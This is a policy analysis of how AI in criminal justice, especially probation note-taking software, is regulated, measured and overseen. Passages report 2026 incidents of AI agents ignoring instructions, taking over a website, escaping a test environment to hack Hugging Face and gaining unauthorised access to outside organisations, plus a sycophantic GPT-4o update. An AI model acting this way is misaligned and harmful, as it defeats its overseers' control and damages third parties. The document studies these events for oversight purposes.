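| Incidents covered | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach; a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental rights law |
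| First report due | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Follow-up | An amended report, if the developer chooses | Updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |

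The thresholds matter more than the deadlines. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Suppose a Dutch probation office used a language model to write up interviews, the notes left out a threat, and the man who made it later killed someone. California's definitions would almost certainly not cover this. The EU code could, because it includes deaths to which a model contributed indirectly. But the ten-day deadline starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a developer that never hears about the omission has no deadline to meet. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories have to tell users and the companies that build on their models how to report an incident, but this helps only if someone at the probation office connects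 the death with the notes.

California's threshold for computing power may also exclude many leading models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with models below the threshold. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it should cover more of these models.

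The EU code also covers near misses, situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Developers must take near misses into account when they assess a model's risks, but they have to report them to the AI Office mainly when the near misses form a pattern connected with a serious incident. A regulator that receives reports only of serious incidents has few cases to learn from and learns of each one after it has happened.

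### What the first reports have shown

Neither system has published any results. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) takes reports from developers and the public through a confidential website, described in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office will begin producing annual summaries in 2027, but Johnson (2025), a reporter at CalMatters, noted that it will anonymise them, so the public will not learn which models were involved. A probation service choosing between two vendors could not use these summaries to find out whose model had caused the reported problems.

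The public learns about incident reports in Europe mainly from spokespeople and journalists. In May 2026, thousands of OpenAI's AI agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website. *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed in September that it had received an incident report from the company. The Commission did not say when the report had arrived or which article of the Act it came under. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the episode met the legal definition of a serious incident, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (Euractiv, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems. It adds that the Act is not entirely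 clear about how severe an incident must be.

That summer an OpenAI agent also escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the story, says that the office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. The requests covered, among other things, how the companies monitor the use of their models.

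Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these events. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. California judged that the hack fell below SB 53's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This follows from the law's definitions, under which a break-in that injures nobody and does less than a billion dollars of damage can count only if the model deceived its own developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, also urges California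 to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that, for now, companies largely decide how, when and what to report. Even so, the EU learned of the German website within months, while the Dutch government had no report of OxRec's faults for seven years. A reporting duty alone would not have changed that, because the Dutch probation service could not have reported faults it had not looked for.

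### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI explained in unusual detail how it had missed the problem.

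OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to how the company trained the update. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's responses, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour answers that agree with the user. The company believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked helpful alone, together weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting flattery.

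The update did well in OpenAI's usual tests and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users received the new version and the company compared their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the company's release checks tested for it. OpenAI therefore had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the good results, and it released the update.

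More users in the A/B test would not have helped. The test measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery.

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Over the weekend it monitored early use and feedback, while users posted examples of the model's absurd praise on social media. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The whole episode lasted about five days, whereas the Dutch probation service used OxRec for another seven months after the Inspectorate's warning.

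OpenAI could reverse the update quickly because it ran every copy of the model in ChatGPT and still had the old version. Users could also see the fault. Someone who shares a weak business plan and is told it is brilliant may well suspect the software, whereas OxRec's wrong scores looked as plausible as correct ones. Users might have liked a GPT-4o that was only slightly more agreeable, and OpenAI had no test that would have caught the change.

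ChatGPT also has so many users that an update can harm many people in five days. If the update gave harmful encouragement to one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users, it reached 500,000 people in that time. By comparison, at 43,500 uses a year, Dutch staff would have used OxRec about 300,000 times in seven years.

Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block releases over bad behaviour even when the A/B test results looked good. It also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a main focus of its safety work. The update had not been tested for counselling because no one had decided to deploy ChatGPT as a counsellor.

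### Whether central logs make monitoring easier

It is generally easier to find out who uses a hosted model, and for what, than to find out the same about a risk tool, because a single company holds the model's logs while courts and probation offices keep theirs separately. OpenAI has described how people use ChatGPT, but no American agency could do the same for sentencing tools across the country. Central logs also help detect rare harms, which almost no trial of a risk tool is large enough to do. More people use ChatGPT in a day than are assessed with OASys in England and Wales in a year.

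Developers can observe harm from a general-purpose model only when it appears in the text of a chat. Ministry of Justice analysts, by contrast, can link a person's risk score to their Police National Computer record two years later to check for reoffending. A developer may know a user only by an email address, and few users would accept the intrusion of having their private chats linked to their medical or police records.

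Searching the logs for dangerous conversations also has the base-rate problem that affects predictions of serious violence. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, and that a program catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In 100 million conversations, it would catch 900 of the 1,000 dangerous ones and flag about 100,000 harmless ones. Staff would have to read about 112 conversations to find each real case, nearly all of them from people who had done nothing wrong.

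Privacy also limits how long the evidence lasts. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, published by act legal, says the Commission wants developers to continuously track and document what leads up to an incident, because that information is often scattered or overwritten by the time a developer hears of it. But a user who deletes a conversation about an illness does not want a record kept, and neither does a business whose contract forbids the developer to store its data.

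For downloadable models, whose developers have no logs of their use, the EU code suggests watching software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media. Those methods might find a model that criminals have built into a virus, but not one running on a prison's own server. The UK AI Security Institute found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026), so logs may become less informative even for models that run on a developer's own servers.

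Any trend is difficult to interpret when the model keeps changing. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, all under the same name. If a probation service found serious errors in 2% of its interview notes in spring and 3% in autumn, the cause might be a new model, new instructions from the vendor or a change in how officers conducted interviews. By the rule of thumb for trials, the service would need to check about 3,800 interviews from each period to reliably detect a difference that small. A service conducting 10,000 interviews a year would need more than four months to collect that many, and the vendor could have changed the model again by then.

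A quicker method, unavailable to bail researchers, is for the service to keep a few hundred recordings, with consent, and run them through each new version before officers start using it. Because the old and new versions would summarise the same interviews, the service would need far fewer of them to detect a change. It could also store the version number with every set of notes. It would then be the only organisation with the recording, the notes, the officer's decision and the person's later record. It could therefore trace the consequences of a threat missing from the notes, which the developer cannot do for any case, despite having far more data.

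## Language models now used in prisons and probation

The probation service in England and Wales already uses software much like the imaginary program that turns interviews into notes. Justice Transcribe records and transcribes meetings between probation officers and people under supervision, then drafts a structured summary for the case record. The Ministry of Justice and HMPPS developed the tool, piloted it in 2025 and gave it to all probation officers in February and March 2026, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. The *AI Action Plan Explorer*, the Ministry of Justice's website on its AI projects, reports that officers had used the tool to summarise more than 1.5 million meetings by 14 September.

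### Purpose and time saved

*Productivity improvement*, an October 2026 case study by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, describes the aim as making more time for work that directly contributes to public protection and rehabilitation. To meet that aim, the tool has to save time and officers have to spend the saved time on supervision. Timing the work could show whether the tool saves time, but checking whether officers spend that time on supervision requires a record of what they do.

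Staff reported that they spent less time on notes than before, kept better records and engaged more effectively with the people they supervised. The Ministry should also time the work, because self-reports can be wrong. Software developers in METR's 2025 experiment believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

The saving of 450,000 staff hours a year is a forecast. The Ministry explained in its *Justice transcribe report 2 june 2026* (2026) that it modelled the figure using assumptions about how many officers use the tool, how many meetings they hold and how much time the tool saves per meeting. The saving would average a little over 40 minutes a week for each of the 12,000 officers who have the tool.

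The Ministry of Justice uses a simpler method to calculate its running totals. In its *Justice transcribe report* (2026), with data to February, it multiplied 150,000 meetings by an assumed ten minutes to get 25,000 hours, and labelled the result an illustrative estimate. Its *Building a faster, fairer, and more accessible system with AI* quotes David Lammy, the Deputy Prime Minister, presenting the same 25,000 hours simply as time saved. By July the total had reached 200,000 hours. *Justice transcribe report 29 july 2026* (2026) acknowledges that the calculation ignores differences in meeting length and type, in how officers use the tool and in summary quality.

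The number of meetings, at least, seems to be in line with the forecast. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026), which HM Inspectorate of Probation commissioned, reports that officers had summarised just over 800,000 meetings by 2 June. Officers summarised about 700,000 more by mid-September, a rate of nearly 2.5 million a year. If each summary saves ten minutes, that rate would save about 410,000 hours a year.

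The ten-minute saving is much less certain. The Ministry of Justice reported a 75% cut in note-taking time from its early pilots, while McClory-Tiarks and colleagues give 50%, and converting either percentage into minutes requires knowing how long notes took before. The saving also depends on how carefully officers check the summaries, and those who save the most time may be checking the least.

### How the Ministry measures errors

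The Ministry appears not to have published an error rate for the notes. It did publish a staff rating of 4.5 out of 5 for usability and effectiveness, but that rating can reflect only the mistakes officers noticed. The algorithmic transparency record might give accuracy figures. Departments are required to produce one from the pilot stage, but this one was still in progress when the Ministry compiled its explorer.

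The Ministry of Justice has announced a study of whether Justice Transcribe can meet the accuracy standards required for transcripts of Crown Court proceedings, which contractors now produce. Probation notes have no stated accuracy standard, which is odd because they can also affect someone's liberty.

An accuracy standard for transcripts would catch only some of the errors in a probation note. The usual measure, word error rate, is the number of words the software got wrong, left out or inserted, divided by the number spoken. A 4,000-word meeting with an error rate of 1% has about 40 such mistakes. Most will be harmless, but one might be a missing "not" that reverses the meaning of a statement. The language model that writes the summary can then add errors, even from a perfect transcript, by omitting a threat or attributing it to the wrong person. A more useful measure for probation is the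 share of officer-approved notes that contain a serious error.

### From a wrong summary to a court report

An error in a summary could already reach a court, though no published investigation appears to have traced one that did. Suppose a man tells his officer that he used to want to hit his former housemate but no longer does. The software misses "no longer", and the summary describes a continuing urge. The officer has another appointment waiting and approves the summary, which goes into nDelius, the case management system.

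Months later, a different officer prepares the man's OASys assessment. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues report that nDelius now has a language-model search function that finds notes with a similar meaning even if the wording differs. A search for violence brings up the sentence about the housemate, and the officer records a current problem with temper. If that answer has a weight of 0.3 in a violence predictor, and the man's score would otherwise have been 28%, the error raises it to 34%, which moves him from low to medium on HMPPS's bands for violence. The officer might also raise his Risk of Serious Harm level.

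The Prison Reform Trust found that staff copy information from one OASys report to the next, so the mistake can outlast the assessment. If the man is convicted of something else, the officer who writes his pre-sentence report, which advises the court on his background and risk, may read the note, the original assessment and the next one. All three describe a violent urge and look like independent evidence, although they come from one misheard sentence. Officers will still need information to complete OASys's successor, Assessing Risks, Needs and Strengths, and case notes are an obvious source.

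The opposite error, in which the summary leaves out a real threat, is harder to find because a later search will not return that threat.

The Ministry is also piloting a tool in courts that turns recorded interviews into draft notes for pre-sentence reports. A practitioner reviews the notes and uses them as one of several sources. An error in the notes could reach a judge without passing through OASys, although the defendant's lawyer can read the report and object.

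Even a low error rate could affect many assessments. If 2% of draft summaries contained a serious error and officers caught half of them, 1% of approved notes would still contain one, or 15,000 of the first 1.5 million. If an officer drew on 20 approved notes for an assessment, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one contained a serious error. These rates are hypothetical, and the real ones will be unknown until the Ministry measures them.

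The Ministry also uses case notes for research. Since September 2025 it has used another AI program, Laurium, to extract information from free text on subjects such as children on remand and prison safety. A consistent error in the summaries could therefore distort policy as well as individual cases. The Ministry lists Laurium as not needing a transparency record.

### AI and the early release scheme

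Since 1 October 2026, eligible prisoners in England and Wales have left prison after a third of their sentence, instead of 40% or 50%. Xinhua's *Early release of prisoners begins in England, Wales under new scheme* (2026) reported that around 700 were released that day and some 4,500 were due out early by June 2027. Neilson's Howard League blog post, *Early release and the progression model*, explains that the government had delayed the start by a month and narrowed eligibility.

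Staff set a release date under the scheme by establishing whether the law covers a prisoner and then calculating a third of the sentence, which requires no prediction. The National's *UK government early prisoner release scheme boosted by AI* (2026) links the scheme to AI, but the Ministry's explorer describes no tool that calculates release dates, retrieves records for release decisions or predicts which prisoners are safe to release, and it sets out no checks for such a tool.

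The right check would depend on which of these jobs the software did. If it calculated release dates, a clerk could recalculate a sample of them, as could have been done for OxRec's scores. If it retrieved documents, someone would have to search the full file for any it had missed, such as a record of a second prison sentence that changes the release date. If it made predictions, it would need a validation study, which would take time.

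AI has a clearer role after release. People who leave early wear electronic tags. The Ministry is expanding a program that compares the GPS locations of tagged people on probation for acquisitive crimes, such as burglary, with recorded crimes. Staff review each match before preparing evidence for the police. Martin Jones, the Chief Inspector of Probation, warned that electronic monitoring had "not kept pace" and could give false assurance. Probation officers will hold more supervision meetings and may record many of them with Justice Transcribe.

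### Proposed uses and the Inspectorate paper's cautions

McClory-Tiarks and colleagues describe the present use of AI in probation as mostly administrative, but proposed uses go much further and would bring AI back to prediction. The government's Independent Sentencing Review suggested in 2025 that AI could assess whether someone is suitable for a community sentence, possibly alongside facial recognition to track people in public places. It also proposed an assistant that would write rehabilitation plans and analyse compliance data to predict who will break the terms of their supervision.

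The paper, which gives its authors' views rather than the Inspectorate's policy, questions whether less paperwork will mean better supervision. Writing notes by hand may be part of how an officer pays attention to someone. Careful checking could also use up the time saved, or the work could move to another organisation. When Hertfordshire Constabulary tried using language models to draft witness statements, the officers taking them saved time, but the police's disclosure officer and the Crown Prosecution Service had more work because they had to disclose every version. The Ministry's count of ten minutes saved per meeting would not include extra work of this kind.

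McClory-Tiarks and colleagues also warn that busy officers may defer to the software, and that data collected for one purpose may be used for another. They recommend a published checklist for probation. The service would have to complete it before adopting a tool and keep using it afterwards, and could withdraw the tool if it caused harm. They model the checklist on the National Police Chiefs' Council's, but argue that probation needs its own because probation decisions shape people's lives over months or years.

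### An American framework

In March 2026, the Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank, published a more detailed procedure, *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice*. It is voluntary guidance for agencies such as courts, police forces and prisons, mainly on systems they buy for a particular job. An appendix covers general-purpose tools, such as chatbots, that staff start using on their own initiative.

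The Council's full procedure would fit Justice Transcribe, because the Ministry chose to deploy it for a defined task. The appendix fits Copilot Chat better. All Ministry staff can use Copilot Chat for drafting, summarising and research, and the Ministry needs no transparency record for it. The appendix recommends that agencies decide which kinds of casework may involve such tools, restrict what staff can enter, and require a responsible professional to review the output. Staff should also record that they used AI, for what purpose, and who checked the result. If a probation officer summarised an interview in Copilot Chat, the service would learn from that record about a use it had never planned.

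The Council's procedure covers all three of the Cambridge researchers' requirements. To define the tool's purpose, an agency has to describe a specific, measurable problem, explain how AI would solve it, and decide how large an improvement would justify the cost. If it cannot, the Council advises it to pause. For comparison, the agency documents its current error rates, tests the tool against existing practice in a pilot, and asks whether the same money would do more good elsewhere. For monitoring, it tracks errors, including differences between demographic groups, and reassesses high-stakes systems every year. A major update or new use requires a new assessment.

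The Council treats efficiency as a weaker argument for a tool when the agency benefits and other people bear the risk of errors. Justice Transcribe fits that description fairly well, unless officers spend the saved time on supervision. The framework's main practical gap is that it gives no sample sizes or acceptable error rates, so an agency could complete every checklist after reading a dozen notes.

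### A testable purpose for Justice Transcribe

The version below uses the five elements of a testable purpose. The numbers are invented.

| Element | A version for Justice Transcribe |
|---|---|
| Decision | What an officer puts on the case record after a meeting |
| Population | Adults on probation whose supervision meetings officers record |
| Outcome | A serious error in the approved note: a missing, invented or distorted statement about a threat, a victim, self-harm, drug use or an address |
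| Threshold | 20 notes with a serious error in a monthly sample of 600 trigger an investigation |
| Measure of success | Officers save ten minutes a meeting, including checking time, and the rate of serious errors is no more than one percentage point above that of handwritten notes |

A separate survey of working time would have to show whether officers spent the ten minutes with the people they supervise.

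### A fair comparison with officers' notes

Officers' own notes also contain errors, so assessors would have to check both kinds of note against recordings of the meetings, without knowing how the officer produced each note.

HMPPS could randomly assign meetings to two groups, with officers using the tool in one and writing their own notes in the other. Asking an officer to do both for the same meeting would require fewer recordings, but an officer who has just written their own note will probably spot more mistakes in the tool's draft than usual. If both methods produced serious errors in 2% of notes, HMPPS would need about 3,100 notes of each kind for an 80% chance of showing that the tool's error rate was no more than one percentage point higher.

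The national rollout has made this trial harder, but HMPPS can still run it by having officers write up a small random sample of meetings by hand.

Assessors should check the software's first draft for serious errors as well as the approved note. If 5% of drafts and 2% of approved notes had serious errors, officers would have corrected about 60% of the faulty drafts. If that share fell, it would be a warning that officers had started to approve drafts without reading them properly, even if a better model kept the final error rate steady.

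### A monitoring plan with a sample size

Suppose the comparison finds that 2% of approved notes contain a serious error. In a random sample of 600 notes a month, assessors would expect to find about 12 with serious errors. Chance alone would produce 20 or more in about 2% of months. If the true rate doubled to 4%, assessors would have about an 82% chance of finding 20 or more in the first month, and a 97% chance of doing so at least once in two months.

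At 45 minutes per note, the checks would take 5,400 hours a year. That is 1.2% of the time the Ministry expects the tool to save, so the time they need is a weak reason for not doing them.

A sample of 600 is too small to compare groups. If 5% of the people recorded had an accent that the software handled poorly, a year's checks would include only about 360 of their meetings, with perhaps seven serious errors. HMPPS would need extra samples for groups like this, and for cases where a missed threat would matter most.

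All these checks depend on keeping recordings of probation meetings long enough to assess them. The recordings are highly sensitive, so HMPPS would need to strictly limit who could listen to them and set a date for deleting them.

### What requires the model's developer

The Ministry built Justice Transcribe but almost certainly did not train the language model it uses, so the Ministry can do much, but not all, of the work alone.

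| Task | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| Define the purpose and the error limits | The Ministry and HMPPS |
| Compare notes and check the monthly sample | HMPPS, if it has the recordings |
| Record which model version drafted each note | The Ministry, if the developer identifies every version |
| Test a new version before officers use it | The Ministry, if the developer gives notice and keeps the old version running |
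| Find out why a new version makes more errors | The Ministry for its own instructions and software; the developer for the model |

The Council on Criminal Justice recommends writing the developer's obligations into the contract. An agency should require notice of any change and revalidation after updates, and should have the right to refuse an update that changes the risk. A large customer could probably secure some of these terms. But a developer that serves millions of customers has little reason to keep an old model running for one probation service, so the right to refuse an update may last only until the developer withdraws the old version.

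The Ministry could also check for unannounced changes by running its stored test recordings through the live system each week and counting the serious errors in the drafts. Wording varies between runs even when the model stays the same, so new wording would be weak evidence of a change, but a sudden rise in errors would justify asking the developer what had changed.

If the Ministry ran a downloadable model on its own servers, it would not need notice of changes, because the model would change only when the Ministry replaced it. But the Ministry would have to maintain and secure the model itself, and might have to accept a less capable one.

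## Legal and theoretical arguments about responsibility

A contract binds a model's developer only to the terms the developer accepts, so a public body with little bargaining power may not get the assurances it needs. The body's own legal duties stay the same whether or not it gets them. Courts in the United States, Canada and England have ruled on what public bodies owe people when using automated or statistical tools on them.

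### Three court rulings

Prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with taking part in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report for his sentencing included COMPAS scores, which were high on all three scales, and a caution that risk scores are not meant to determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. The judge nevertheless cited the scores, along with the crime's seriousness and Loomis's record under supervision, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

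Loomis objected that he could not check a score whose formula was a trade secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld his sentence. It reasoned that he had seen the same scores as the judge, could dispute them with other evidence, and could check the 21 listed answers about his criminal history. Checking those answers would not reveal every error, because a program can turn correct answers into a wrong score, as OxRec did.

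The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. A score may not determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether they can be supervised safely in the community. Any sentencing report that includes the scores must also carry four warnings about their accuracy:

- The company keeps its method of weighting the facts secret.
- Nobody has validated the tool on people in Wisconsin.
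- Some studies question whether it disproportionately rates minority defendants as high risk.
- Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

These limits are weaker than they appear, because a judge who reads the warnings still cannot tell whether a score of 8 should have been a 6. The court also accepted that "other independent factors" supported the sentence, but COMPAS scores rest largely on criminal history, which the judge had already counted separately.

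In England and Wales, the Court of Appeal went further in *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020). The force had used facial recognition software in Cardiff to compare passers-by with a watchlist, and Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged this use in court. The court found it unlawful, partly because the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had withheld details of its training data as commercially confidential. The court thought this understandable but held that it did not excuse the force, which could not pass its equality duty to anyone else. The court also held that having an officer review each match was not enough to meet that duty, because people make mistakes too.

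Of the three cases, Canada's *Ewert v Canada* (2018) deals most directly with validation. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, argued that nobody had shown that five tools used to assess his psychology and risk were accurate for Indigenous people. He had been raising the issue since 2000. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the prison service had broken its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate, because it knew of the concern and had not investigated it. The court rejected his constitutional claims, and it declared the breach but did not ban the tools.

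| Case | Rule | Could it bind a private developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Loomis | A score cannot decide the sentence and must come with written warnings | No; it binds Wisconsin's courts and the officials who write sentencing reports |
| Bridges | A public body must take reasonable steps to check for bias, even if the vendor withholds details | Not one that only sells software, though the equality duty also covers companies that carry out public functions |
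| Ewert | The prison service must take reasonable steps to check that its tools are accurate for Indigenous prisoners | No; the statute applies to the prison service |

None of the courts found that the tool it examined was biased. Bridges and Ewert won because public bodies had not checked for bias, so a similar body could meet its duty by running a proper test, whatever the result. It might then face a different legal claim if it ignored the result.

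The Bridges rule applies easily to a general-purpose model. A probation service that uses one to write up interviews must consider whether the model makes more mistakes about some ethnic groups than others. The service can check this without the developer's training data by comparing the notes with the recordings. The rule may also affect developers indirectly, since a public body that cannot test a product has a legal reason not to buy it.

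### Why nobody was able to check

A duty to check achieves little if the people responsible cannot carry it out. Zilka and colleagues found that the officers, local managers and ethics committees who share this duty in Britain often lack the means to fulfil it.

Officers usually have no say in which tools they use and see only the tools' output. In prisons, the governor appoints a manager to make sure security decisions are fair and to collect data on whether they affect some groups more than others. But the program that recommends security levels relies partly on intelligence reports, which staff cannot easily verify and prisoners cannot effectively challenge.

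Local managers also see too few cases to detect racial differences in error rates. Suppose a program wrongly recommends higher security for 10% of white prisoners and 20% of Black prisoners, and a prison assesses 30 Black prisoners a year. On average, six of them would be wrongly assessed each year, compared with three if their error rate were 10%. But even at a 10% rate, chance would produce six or more errors in about one year in 14. A national body with thousands of cases could detect the difference easily.

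Several police forces send new data projects to ethics committees before deployment. These committees are often made up of volunteers and can only advise. According to Zilka and colleagues, the committees often see a project after the force has put a lot of time and money into it, which creates pressure to approve it or patch any problems.

The timing of a review can change the right decision, even for a committee that resists pressure to approve. Suppose a tool costs £1 million and its benefits, net of any harm, are worth £300,000. A committee that reviews the proposal at the start should reject it. If the police force has already spent £900,000, finishing the tool costs only £100,000 more, so approving it is sensible.

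The Home Office strongly rejected the suggestion that police forces were using these technologies without proper evaluation. Zilka and colleagues could not establish what the evaluations were or who made sure they happened. They concluded that local managers were probably not equipped for the job, but this was a judgement based mostly on documents. The Dutch investigation of OxRec, which had inside access, later found much the same problem.

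### Duties on whoever uses the tool

All three rulings put the duty on the public body that uses the tool, and there are good reasons to leave it there. The harm a tool does depends on the decision it informs. COMPAS was meant to help corrections staff with placements, supervision and treatment, and its developer has said he did not design it for sentencing, according to *2015-16 Term*, a page of Wisconsin case summaries. Wisconsin's courts used it for sentencing anyway, so it was reasonable to make them justify that use.

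The deployer is also better placed to know which mistakes matter. Durham's HART tool was deliberately designed to overrate a suspect's risk more often than underrate it. *How do ‘technical’ design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools* (Yeung and Harkens, 2023) points out that this made little sense for the programme HART served. Only people rated as moderate risk could join the programme and avoid prosecution, so rating a low-risk person as high risk did not affect whether they could join. The errors that mattered moved someone into or out of the moderate-risk group, and a designer could see this only by knowing the programme's rules.

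Yeung and Harkens argue that technical choices made while building a tool can break the law before anyone uses it. In their view, a choice that makes overestimates of risk more likely conflicts with an arrested person's right to be presumed innocent. They would therefore require the brief for any criminal justice tool to include legal principles, and its builders to work with lawyers throughout. They think nobody should use a tool unless its builders can demonstrate that it complies with those principles.

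That proposal suits a tool that a police force commissions, but the developer of a general-purpose model trains it before knowing whether a court or a police force will be a customer. Yeung and Harkens also argue that public bodies must be able to give reasons for their decisions, which counts against tools built on deep neural networks, whose outputs are hard to explain. All large language models are deep neural networks, so on this view one could perhaps take notes for a probation officer, but it should not recommend whom to detain.

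### Dangers that exist without a deployer

If duties depended only on use, nobody would be responsible for some of the most serious dangers. When an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment in 2026 and hacked another company, no customer had deployed it. The same is true if someone steals a model's weights. A model that gives useful advice on making a weapon is dangerous in a homework app as well as in a laboratory, and the app's maker is unlikely to have the expertise to test for that danger.

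Developers can also run some tests far more cheaply than their customers. If 1,000 public bodies each spent £20,000 checking the same model for the same general bias, they would together spend £20 million repeating a test that the developer could have run once.

The best objection to holding developers responsible is that they could have to answer for uses they never knew about, and might respond by forbidding anything sensitive, including uses that would help people. This objection applies mainly to rules that make developers liable for everything their customers do, and much less to rules that make each party responsible for what it can find out and change.

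| Problem | Developer's duty | Deployer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| The model can help with an attack in any product | Test for this before release, and restrict or withhold the model if necessary | Report signs of misuse |
| The model makes more errors about some groups | Publish test results and allow outside testing | Test it on its own cases |
| Staff start using the model for a more serious decision | State known limits and forbidden uses | Justify the new use and decide which errors are tolerable |
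| The model changes | Give notice and identify each version | Retest before relying on the new version |

When a developer and its customer share responsibility for a model's safety, each may assume that the other has done the testing. The developer can say that safety depends on how the model is used, while the customer can point to the long safety report that came with it. The Bridges ruling offers a good way to prevent this. Under the ruling, a police force can pay a company to help it check for bias, but the force remains responsible if nobody does. A law could likewise stop developers from using their terms of service to pass their own testing duties to customers.

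### The case for prohibition

Some critics object to using these tools at all, and think that dividing up the duties would not solve the problem. Police data records whom the police stopped and arrested, not who committed crimes, and documenting the data cannot change that. If a tool built on this data should not help decide who goes to prison, publishing its purpose and test results may only make it look more respectable.

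The aftermath of the Loomis case gives this argument some support. The court attached a list of warnings to COMPAS, but equivant, the company that sells it, presented the ruling as good news. Its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* is subtitled "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing" and quotes the court's conclusion that proper use of the tool does not violate a defendant's rights. This is accurate, but a county official who read only the headline would not learn that nobody had validated the tool for Wisconsin. Still, this is one company's publicity, and it does not show that any judge trusted the scores more because of it.

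Campaigners differ on how much to prohibit. Statewatch called on the Ministry of Justice to stop its homicide prediction project. Fair Trials, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence for Use in Criminal Justice Systems in the EU*, proposes strict standards and would ban any system that cannot meet them. Each system would undergo an independent public assessment for the particular purpose and place in which it would be used, including whether something other than AI could achieve the same aim. Tools that inform decisions about detention would have to favour release, and defendants would receive an explanation they could understand without an expert.

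Fair Trials wants proof before deployment that a system has no discriminatory impact, direct or indirect, which could amount to a ban. The COMPAS dispute showed that no imperfect tool can treat groups equally on every measure of fairness when their recorded reoffending rates differ. If any difference between groups on these measures counts as discriminatory, every reoffending score will fail the standard. Fair Trials would need to specify which differences are unacceptable for a particular decision, or argue openly for prohibition.

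Courts can also prohibit a tool. Yeung and Harkens describe SyRI, a Dutch system that linked government records to find people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. A court in The Hague declared it unlawful in 2020. Such a ban is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because a model that should not rank prisoners for release may be acceptable for translating a letter to one of them. The ban would have to cover a particular use, and someone would have to notice when staff broke it.

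### Rules that protect worse human decisions

Strict requirements for tools can also do harm if people doing the same job face no such requirements. A judge can send someone to prison on an unvalidated hunch. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin raised this concern in the Loomis case. It observed that much of the criminal justice system relies on untested intuition and standard practice, and it warned judges to be "cautious when reaching high consequence conclusions about human nature" by intuition.

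Suppose people make threats in 1,000 probation interviews a year. Officers miss 60 of the threats when they write their own notes and 40 when they use software. A rule that allowed no more than 20 misses with the software would block its use, and officers would go on missing 60. The rule's supporters would have prevented a visible failure of software, but officers would miss 20 more threats a year than they would with the software, and nobody would count those misses.

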